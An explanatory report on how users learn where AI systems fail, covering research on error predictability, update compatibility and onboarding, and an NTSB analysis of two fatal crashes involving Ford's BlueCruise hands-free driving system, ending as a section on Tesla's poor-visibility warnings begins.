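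The payoffs may explain part of this last result. Marvin was wrong on 15% of the objects outside the rule, so accepting its verdict on them earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and even workers who knew the rule had little reason to act on it. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones. This probably removed some honest workers who never found the rule. If so, ordinary users would learn more slowly than the results suggest.

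Clinicians and drivers have a harder task than these workers, who found out after every object whether they had chosen well. Errors can also look random because the user can't see what they depend on. If a car stops detecting lane markings whenever the contrast in its camera image falls below some value, the driver may notice only that the system works on a certain road on some days but not others.

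Bansal and colleagues advise developers to choose the model with more predictable errors when two are about equally accurate, and sometimes to give up a little accuracy for predictability. There is still little evidence on which error patterns people learn best, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared them.

### How a better version can do worse

An update can undo what a user has learned. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal's group proposed a score for how far a new version preserves the successes of the old one:

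compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, but the new one fails on 10 cases the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. Suppose a user knows exactly which cases the old version gets right. She accepts its answers on those 80 and correctly works out the other 20 herself, so together they are right on all 100. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she accepts ten wrong answers and the pair is right on only 90. The software's 15 newly correct answers don't help her yet, because she still works out those cases herself.

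A smaller improvement might serve her better at first. A version that was right on 83 cases, including all 80 that the old one got right, would have a compatibility of 100%, and she and the system together would still be right on every case. The version that is right on 85 becomes more useful once she has learned where it fails, since she then has only 15 cases to work out herself. She never gets that benefit if updates arrive faster than she can learn where each new version fails.

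Bansal's group found that the usual training methods did not produce compatible updates in any of the three high-stakes domains they tested. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training aims to reduce errors and takes no account of which cases the previous version got right. Their remedy adds a penalty for new mistakes:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Training minimises a loss that includes dissonance, which measures the new model's errors on cases that the old model got right. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to dissonance. According to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a higher λ will probably make the update more compatible but less accurate, because it forces the new model to make predictions similar to the old one's.

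### Revised software in the clinic and on the road

A hospital can measure compatibility before it installs a new version of its diagnostic software by running both versions on stored scans with known diagnoses. It should calculate the score separately for patients with and without the disease. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 screening examinations show a cancer, and that the old version marks 54 of the cancers and wrongly marks 497 healthy examinations. It is then right on 9,497 examinations. If the new version misses six of those 54 cancers and makes no other new mistakes, it is right on 9,491 of the 9,497, so overall compatibility is 99.9%. For the cancers alone, it is only 48/54, or 88.9%. The hospital could also show its radiologists the six newly missed cancers, and they might learn more from these than from either percentage.

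Carmakers can update a car's driving software wirelessly, often called an over-the-air update. The car may then behave differently from one day to the next, and its driver has no stored cases on which to compare the old and new versions.

Suppose a driver has learned on his way to work that the car holds its lane through a long bend but drifts at a certain exit. An update fixes the drift but makes the car run wide in the bend. He still grips the wheel at the exit, where he no longer needs to, and relaxes in the bend. Even if the new version handles bends better on average across all the manufacturer's cars, it may have poor compatibility with what he has learned about the roads he knows.

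The manufacturer could run the old and new versions of the software on recordings from the road and tell drivers which situations the new version handles worse, as well as which features it adds. Recordings work well for checking whether the software still detects a stopped vehicle, but they are less useful for testing steering, because a recording doesn't change when the new version would have steered differently.

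### Descriptions of weak spots

Developers can also tell users where a system is weak. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". These behaviour descriptions identify patterns in the AI's answers but don't explain individual answers. The researchers wanted descriptions to be simple, to help users decide what to do, and to cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore messages that appear constantly.

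The researchers recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded 16, mostly for failing an attention check. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with descriptions of how the AI behaved on the types of item it often got wrong. The researchers told both groups with AI that it was 90% accurate, but they had fixed its answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items of one difficult type and one of five of another.

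Participants given descriptions were more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks, by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and neither form of help made a clear difference. Overall accuracy with descriptions was not significantly higher than with the AI's answers alone in any task, so the experiment is only modest evidence for the descriptions themselves.

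The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without AI. The descriptions removed that disadvantage, because participants could tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look.

On the reviews, the descriptions made no clear difference to accuracy in the weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong. But a review can only be genuine or fake, so when the AI's answer had a 20% chance of being right, participants who always chose the opposite would have been right 80% of the time. They evidently didn't do this consistently. A clinician could rarely use this strategy, because knowing that one diagnosis is probably wrong does not tell her which of the others is right.

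Participants with descriptions also tended to rely more on the AI for the ordinary items, which had no description. This helped them, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. But it means people may take a missing description as reassurance, much as they do a missing mark on a mammogram. Both weak groups in the experiment had descriptions. If there had been a third that developers had overlooked, the descriptions of the other two could have made users more likely to accept wrong answers in it.

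The participants were not experts, and nothing serious depended on their answers. Radiologists might notice more of the failures on their own, in which case descriptions would help them less.

### What clinicians learn before they start

A short tutorial before first use, which researchers call onboarding, can correct many false beliefs. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, tested this with 20 doctors from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all of them radiologists or radiology residents. The doctors used software that marked nodules on lung CT scans and estimated whether they were malignant. The tutorial used three scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the software had missed. Half the doctors also answered questions about the software and received feedback.

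The researchers measured the doctors' mental models with 11 questions about what the software could and could not do. The average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. The extra questions and feedback made no clear difference, and scores did not improve further after the doctors had used the software on seven more scans. Seven scans are not many, but the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on its radiologists to learn where the software fails as they work.

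Half the doctors also received a list of each nodule's characteristics, such as size and margin, meant to explain the software's estimate. Their trust in the software fell as they used it. Some had noticed that it gave different estimates for nodules with the same listed characteristics. Two expert radiologists had written the lists by hand, so the lists could not show what the software based its estimates on, and the loss of trust may have been reasonable.

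The doctors gave correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments before they saw the software's output, and in 100 with its help. Every doctor had received a tutorial, so the study can't show whether the better mental models contributed to the improvement.

For *Hello AI* (2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides where the software fails, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset what its developers had designed it to do best and what its medical "point of view" was, for example whether it tended to grade cancers too severely. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

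*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google turned such requests into training materials. Accuracy figures were little use to pathologists who did not know how often they made the same errors. The team therefore compared the software with unassisted pathologists and found that it was better at separating grades 1 and 2, the two lowest grades of cancer, where pathologists tended to grade too high. From this they derived the rule that a pathologist who is unsure between the two grades should think carefully about the software's suggestion if it is grade 1.

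Twenty pathologists then used the software in an eight-week study and received a short summary of the training each week. Of the 17 who gave full feedback at the end, nine mentioned the rule.

| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it | 69% | 72% |

The two groups performed about equally well without AI, so general skill probably doesn't explain why they performed differently with it. But the researchers made this comparison only after the study, and pathologists who paid more attention to the software may have both remembered the rule and used the software better.

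For *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students. They write that researchers still don't understand well how to introduce AI to users without a technical background. Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes an onboarding system for radiology developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. David Sontag, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors may one day have to complete similar training before using AI to make treatment decisions.

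### False beliefs that persist

Users usually start with some idea of how a system works. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a study for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. People who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours defended a base with two groups of five soldiers. They could command both groups or hand one over to an AI.

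The researchers had deliberately given the AI weaknesses that made it perform poorly in about a third of the attacks. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of soldiers was odd, the AI's soldiers walked towards the enemy without shooting. After playing, participants could study replays with explanations of what led to each of the AI's actions.

Participants' mental models and results improved after they received the explanations, but the researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Participants became better at choosing when to use the AI, and some also learned to prevent its failures. Once these participants understood the weakness in the bottom left of the map, they moved their soldiers to draw enemies away from there.

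Many participants began with firm but wrong ideas about the AI. Commercial games had led them to expect it to perform well nearly always, and after a few failures some dismissed it as terrible. Others understood the explanations but rejected them because no human would fail that way. Some thought the AI was "scared" of large enemies. The researchers gave participants more instruction than most car buyers get. They guided them through the explanations, had them read some aloud, and showed them sharply contrasting examples of good and bad performance.

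Drivers may make the same mistake about what is easy. A stopped vehicle in plain view is easy for a person to see, so drivers may find it hard to believe that their car could miss it. A lesson with a recording of such a failure would probably convince them more than a sentence in a manual.

The study's researchers also knew the exact rule they were teaching because they had planted the failures, an advantage that real training seldom has.

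### When there is no clear boundary to teach

Developers often don't know where their own system fails. The pathologists in Cai's study asked how the software performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue. At first the team couldn't tell them, because the experts who labelled the training images had recorded the grade of the cancer but not the condition of the tissue. Adding these labels was expensive, and the team did so only when the software had almost stopped improving and they needed to know why. Individual engineers also knew of odd errors, such as the software marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, but nobody had compiled them.

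Developers can't always remove a weakness they know about. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners reported that fixing one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways, and the right training data may be scarce. They see behaviour descriptions as a way to work with an imperfect system in the meantime.

Sometimes a system's failures may follow no simple rule. Druce's group trained an AI to play the video game Amidar until it regularly finished most or all of the first level. It seemed to dodge its enemies skilfully. But when the researchers removed some enemies, or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed, even though these changes made the game no harder. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. A user who had watched it play well for hours would have had no warning of this.

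Knowing where a system fails helps users only if they learn its limits and remember them. Almost half the pathologists who gave feedback did not mention the most important rule, despite weekly reminders. Drivers may get no reminders, and someone who hires a car is unlikely to read a manual of several hundred pages before setting off. The manual can also be incomplete, as the one for Ford's hands-free system was.

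Designers can reduce how much users have to remember. Diagnostic software that recognises crushed tissue could show its accuracy on such samples next to its answer. A carmaker could prevent a feature from switching on in conditions where tests have shown it to be unreliable. Neither measure helps with failures that the developer hasn't found, or with a stopped vehicle that the car doesn't detect.

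## Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free driving system

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (about 115 km/h), and three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation system, in its hands-free mode. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures but cannot impose them. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from the cars' recorders. The recordings show where each driver's eyes were pointing in the five seconds before the crash and, for one car, what its sensors detected in the last two.

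### Two modes and their displays

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. It has two modes:

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roads | Most roads with clear lane markings | Mapped motorways that Ford has selected |
| How the car checks on the driver | Camera and steering-wheel sensor | Camera |
| Highest cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

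The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode. The car can change mode by itself, for example when the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode.

During the San Antonio driver's trip, the car twice switched to hands-required mode and displayed a request to hold the wheel. He did so within two seconds both times, so he evidently understood this part of the display. But the icons only show a driver what to do with his hands. The NTSB describes nothing in the displays that would show him whether the car will slow for a stopped vehicle, which depends partly on the car's speed.

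### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear view

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston in the centre lane of Interstate 10. His Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit the back of a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the same lane. The Honda's driver died.

The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may have been the reason. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Police found its hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the filament of one bulb had stretched, as happens when a lit bulb takes a sudden blow. The Ford's driver remembered no lights, only "a black thing". The driver of a Chevrolet, who had changed lanes to avoid the Honda about 5 to 15 seconds earlier, didn't remember any lights either.

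The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A simple calculation shows how much of that time the driver needed:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s². The last column shows how long before impact a driver must notice the obstacle to stop just short of it. (The distances are rounded separately.)

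| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Latest moment to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 mph | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m | 2.9 s |
| 72.4 mph | 49 m | 75 m | 123 m | 3.8 s |
| 74.7 mph | 50 m | 80 m | 130 m | 3.9 s |

He could therefore have noticed the Honda as late as four seconds before impact and still stopped. That assumes he reacted in 1.5 seconds, but a distracted driver may take longer. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, Horrey and Wickens found that drivers took about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard if they had glanced inside the car briefly, but two seconds if they had glanced for more than 1.6 seconds. If he took two seconds to react, he would have had to notice the Honda about 4.4 seconds before impact to stop in time.

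He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The driver monitoring system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. The second alert came early enough for him to stop, with about four seconds to spare. But it indicated only that he had been looking away, because the driver monitoring system had no information about the Honda.

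In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for one second in total. Such brief glances would probably have been enough if he had been expecting trouble. In laboratory tests, people can spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contain one. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found that when only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, people given a brief view missed 57% of them. The same low-prevalence effect makes radiologists miss rare cancers, and a car stopped in the middle of a nearly empty motorway is even rarer.

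### Philadelphia: speed, alcohol and probably a phone

At 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at 72.4 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane ahead of her, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

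The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08. A separate blood sample, which police obtained under a warrant, also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. The available reports do not give the time of that sample, so the result is weak evidence of her state during the crash. Newsday reports that she is charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and that no trial date had been set when the NTSB presented its findings in March 2026.

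Her eyes pointed forwards throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A photograph the monitoring camera took two seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and a dark, flat object in her left hand. The NTSB believes it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators couldn't examine the phone for other uses.

The road curved, so the Elantra was visible from only about 524 feet (160 metres) away. Stopping from 72.4 mph takes 123 metres, which left the driver about one second to notice that the Elantra wasn't moving. At 45 mph she would have had five seconds. A Hyundai Genesis had been ahead of her in the same lane, and its driver swerved round the stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until it swerved, which would have left her even less time, but the recording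 is too short to show when the Genesis changed lanes.

An attentive, sober driver at 72 mph might therefore have hit the Elantra too, though probably at a lower speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the posted limit would probably have had time to at least begin avoiding it. The car was already speeding, at about 77 mph, before BlueCruise came on, but the system then kept it above 70 mph through the work zone.

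### Why neither car braked

Two functions could have slowed the cars, and a third could have warned the drivers.

Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, even when the sensors have detected it. Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the rule does not cover a car that the sensors detected moving before it stopped. Ford set the rule because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stationary vehicles, and sudden, needless braking could endanger the traffic behind. Both Fords were travelling above 65 mph, so the adaptive cruise control would not have slowed them for the stopped vehicles, whether or not the sensors detected them.

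Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, and it was switched on in both cars. It combines camera and radar signals, gives each detected vehicle a confidence level from 0 to 5, and brakes only at level 5. Forward collision warning needs less certainty.

The main BlueCruise recorder in the Philadelphia car shows how far the system was from braking:

| Time before impact | Vehicle recorded ahead | Confidence |
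| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and to the right (probably the Genesis) | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 0 |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 |

The system requested a collision warning between the last of these readings and the impact. Nobody knows whether the warning sounded, but it would have come far too late to help.

The forward camera's picture from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres away, but the camera system never registered it as a threat. The detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from the radar alone. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from that instant, it would have hit the Elantra only about 6 mph more slowly, so the requirement for high confidence made little difference in the final half-second. To make a larger difference, a system that required less confidence would have had to accept weaker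 signals much earlier, and the recording doesn't show whether there were any.

There is no such record for San Antonio because the recorder that should have stored it saved nothing from the crash. Other recorders show that emergency braking was on and that the system never requested braking, but they don't show whether the sensors had detected the Honda.

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. It listed high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles among the difficulties. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities, but it relied on Ford's statements and existing tests and did not test a car at motorway speed at night. The Mach-E had done well in the existing tests, but the fastest emergency-braking tests with a stopped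 vehicle were at 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe.

### The price of braking for nothing

Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but has trouble with stationary ones, because the many overpasses and barriers a car passes also return a signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 500 stationary objects an hour and mistakes one in 100,000 for a vehicle in its lane. It then brakes unnecessarily once every 200 hours. If it meets a vehicle actually stopped in its lane once every 2,000 hours, it has ten false alarms for every real emergency, even if it detects every stopped vehicle.

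Engineers can demand more evidence before the car brakes, which reduces the false alarms but also means that it misses more stopped vehicles. How much evidence they should demand depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that the object is a stopped vehicle in the car's path, braking is worthwhile when

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × harm from braking for nothing

Suppose that braking for a real stopped vehicle prevents 20 times as much harm as a false braking causes. The car should then brake whenever *p* is above about 5%. If the true ratio is anywhere near 20, a system that waits until it is almost certain is too reluctant to brake. But nobody has published the ratio for Ford's system, and it must vary with the traffic. If a lorry is following closely, braking hard for a road sign may cause the kind of crash the system is supposed to prevent. On the almost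 empty road in San Antonio, the same mistake would probably have done little more than frighten the driver.

Deciding whether to brake is harder at high speed because the car has to do it from further away. To stop without hitting an obstacle, it must start braking 29 metres away at 45 mph and 75 metres away at 72.4 mph. The sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object at long range, according to Ford, so waiting gives the system better evidence but leaves it less distance to stop.

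Late braking can still save lives, however. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at full force 146 feet (45 metres) away. In one study of American crashes, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower. A system that can't be sure in time to avoid a crash may therefore still be sure in time to make it survivable. (A US braking standard that applies to most new cars from 2029 will require emergency braking to activate at these speeds, also at night.)

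The early mammography programs were set the opposite way. They marked most healthy examinations, because a radiologist could look at a mark and dismiss it. An emergency brake usually acts before the driver can judge whether braking is right, so it has to stay inactive in doubtful cases. As a result, when a car drives on towards something at 75 mph in the dark, its failure to brake is almost no evidence that the road is clear.

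### What the owner's manual left out

The manual warned that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention that above 65 mph the car would not slow for a stationary vehicle it had detected. The NTSB called the manual's account of emergency braking "somewhat conflicting". The manual said that the function could detect stationary vehicles and worked up to the car's maximum speed, but elsewhere it said that darkness and other conditions could impair the function.

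This omission matters because the missing rule is simple. Bansal's group found that people learn an error boundary more easily when a short rule describes it, such as "above 65 mph, cruise control will not slow for a stopped vehicle". (This rule covers only cruise control, and emergency braking may still act.) Drivers learn the rule poorly from experience because they may use the system for years without meeting a stopped vehicle at that speed. Below 65 mph the same car may slow for one, so they have no reason to suspect that the behaviour changes.

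The NTSB nevertheless concludes that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. The conclusion is harder to follow in the Philadelphia case, because the NTSB also writes that it could not establish how well that driver knew the system. Even a driver who knows a car well may not know about a limit that its manual doesn't mention.

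Knowing the limit might not have prevented the deaths. The San Antonio driver told Ford he was "definitely paying attention to the road", so he may not have thought he was relying on the car.

### Five seconds, and a glance to start again

Ford's driver monitoring system uses a camera on top of the steering column to track the driver's head and eyes. The system divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel and the central screen, and counts the driver as looking at the road only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone.

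If the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, the system normally shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message appears silently and the chime follows three seconds later. The system then gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes the car, either to about 6 mph or to a standstill.

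In the five seconds before the first alert, a car travelling at 74.7 mph covers 167 metres, more than the 130 metres it needs to stop. A driver who looks away when an obstacle is less than 167 metres ahead can therefore hit it before the alert. Any look at the windscreen that the camera detects, even for 0.2 seconds, restarts the five-second count. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, and so spend 96% of the journey not looking at the road without ever receiving an alert.

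The San Antonio driver's last five seconds looked like this:

| Looking at | Duration | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each of his glances at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the limit that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), advises makers of in-car devices to design for. The glances were dangerous because he looked at the road so little between them.

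To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, a system must alert drivers when they look away from the road for three seconds, or when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. The ten-second count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds.

It's uncertain whether these rules would have saved the Honda's driver. The three-second limit alone would have made no difference in the last five seconds, when no look away lasted longer than 1.6. The ten-second rule might have. The two earlier alerts show that the Ford's driver had already looked away twice for at least five seconds each time. But between the second alert and the start of the detailed recording there is a gap of about three seconds, and if he looked at the road for two of them, the count would have started again. (The NTSB puts his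 total time looking away at 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30. This includes all of the first long look, which must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash.)

### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia the monitoring system failed in a different way. The NTSB took a similar Mach-E, adjusted the seat and wheel to match the photograph from the crash, and had a test driver hold a phone on top of the steering wheel. The camera sits lower and faces the driver, so it can't see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

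When the test driver looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly classified him as not looking at the road. When he looked at the phone, which was higher up, between him and the road, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. This was one test with one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. Still, the result is unsurprising given the camera's position, and it fits well with the photograph from the crash. In the last five seconds before the crash, the system had rated her as attentive with high confidence.

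She had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. The NTSB thinks she probably held the phone where she did to avoid another. If so, the system had influenced where she held her phone without getting her to put it away.

Ford had designed the system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate drowsiness warning relies on small variations in the driver's steering, so it cannot detect a drowsy driver while the hands-free system is steering.

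Even a camera that recognised every phone would not measure attention. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), which the NTSB cites, some drivers who had their eyes on a hazard and their hands on the wheel still failed to act because they expected the car to deal with it. This is the strong form of automation bias. An alert that sends a driver's eyes back to the road can't correct that expectation.

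### Causes and recommendations

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which resulted from over-reliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis. It again cited over-reliance on the automation. Her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without its speed-limit function also contributed.

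The finding of over-reliance is an inference in both cases, since neither driver gave the NTSB an interview. It is more convincing for San Antonio, because few drivers who had to steer would look away at a navigation screen for five seconds or more, twice within half a minute. In Philadelphia, alcohol could explain much of the behaviour attributed to over-reliance.

The speed-limit function reads road signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but drivers can leave it off or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. It was evidently off in Philadelphia, because the car was travelling faster than the 65 mph the function would have allowed. Even 65 mph would have been 20 mph over the work zone's limit, and it is the speed at which cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles.

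The NTSB asked Ford to make two changes in new cars. The monitoring system should respond to repeated short glances, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and issue alerts sooner. BlueCruise should run only when emergency braking, which drivers can currently disable, is switched on, and it should have sensible limits on speeding. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, better crash records and automatic crash notification in all new cars with partial automation. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for such systems, including maximum speeds that match what they can handle.

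None of the six new recommendations specifically asks Ford to tell drivers about the 65 mph limit. The NTSB considers warnings and instructions fairly ineffective, and prefers designs that keep drivers involved. For example, some systems hold the lane less precisely and let the driver share the steering. The driver feels the imperfection and stays more alert, which is a reason not to make a car's behaviour as smooth as possible. But this works only when the driver's hands are on the wheel. A clear statement of what the car will not do seems worth adding to a hands-free system, since it would cost almost nothing.

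Before the NTSB's hearing, Ford called BlueCruise a "convenience feature" that follows industry standards and is "safe and clear to use" (Claims Journal, *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*, 2026). The first half of that claim has some support. The NTSB praises Ford for restricting hands-free driving to selected roads and for watching the driver's eyes, where some other carmakers have relied only on pressure on the steering wheel. Two American organisations that rate such systems had also placed BlueCruise above many of its competitors. But the system isn't clear to use, because its manual leaves out a limit that applies at ordinary motorway speeds.

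WardsAuto notes that NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation also opened an inquiry into the crashes. Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order recalls.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Two crashes can't show whether BlueCruise makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. Ford said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had it, and BlueCruise may have prevented other crashes, which would have gone unreported.

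The NTSB cites good evidence that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. In a 2024 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, Jessica Cicchino examined whether partial automation, which continuously controls steering and speed, brings any further benefit. She compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance functions. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, she found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. Ford describes BlueCruise in much the same way.

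The study covered cars from model years 2013 to 2019 and included no Fords, so it provides little evidence about a newer hands-free system. It also compared cars with and without the feature, so if owners seldom switched it on, a real effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

Other research suggests why a benefit might fail to appear. Several studies of ordinary driving found that people handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when partial automation is on. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. All the cars required constant supervision, so the difference suggests that design or marketing affects what drivers believe their cars can do, although different makes may also attract different drivers. If a system steers more steadily than a person but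 its driver watches the road less, the two effects could roughly cancel out. This would fit the insurance institute's result, but its study did not measure what drivers were doing.

### Crashes that leave no record

Calculating crash rates more accurately would require knowing how many crashes happen with partial automation switched on and how many miles people drive with it. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require carmakers to report both. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report certain serious crashes if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but the reports are a poor basis for comparison.

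From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. The gap may partly reflect how many cars use these systems and how well they work, but the NTSB thinks it mostly reflects how carmakers learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send crash information to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports list this as the source. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has inflated.

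Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The state police had asked the NTSB for help investigating the crash, which involved BlueCruise.

The cars' records had large gaps too. The main BlueCruise recorder in the San Antonio car stored nothing. Ford suggested that a loss of electrical power might explain this, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The recorder in the Philadelphia car stored only two seconds of data from before the impact, with images 160 pixels wide. No recorder in either car logged whether the speed-limit function was on.

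American law does not require cars to record this information. The standard crash recorder must store data such as speed and braking, but not whether the car was steering itself. To read the rest of the data, investigators needed Ford's help and a tool that is not commercially available. The NTSB writes that without Ford's help, neither its staff nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

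## Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

The drivers of the two Fords had no sign that their cars had failed to detect the vehicles ahead. Tesla's cars have a function that is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view of the road. NHTSA is investigating whether this function works, after nine crashes in which it apparently warned the driver too late or not at all.

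The cars were using the system Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways, but it is partial driving automation, so the driver has to watch the road at all times.

### From four crashes to nine

FSD relies only on cameras to view the road. Tesla's cars used to have radar as well, but the company began dropping it in mid-2021. Tesla then added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which must recognise when the camera image is too poor and alert the driver in time to respond. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and a change of exposure with some bright light. The system is for conditions that these measures can't fix.

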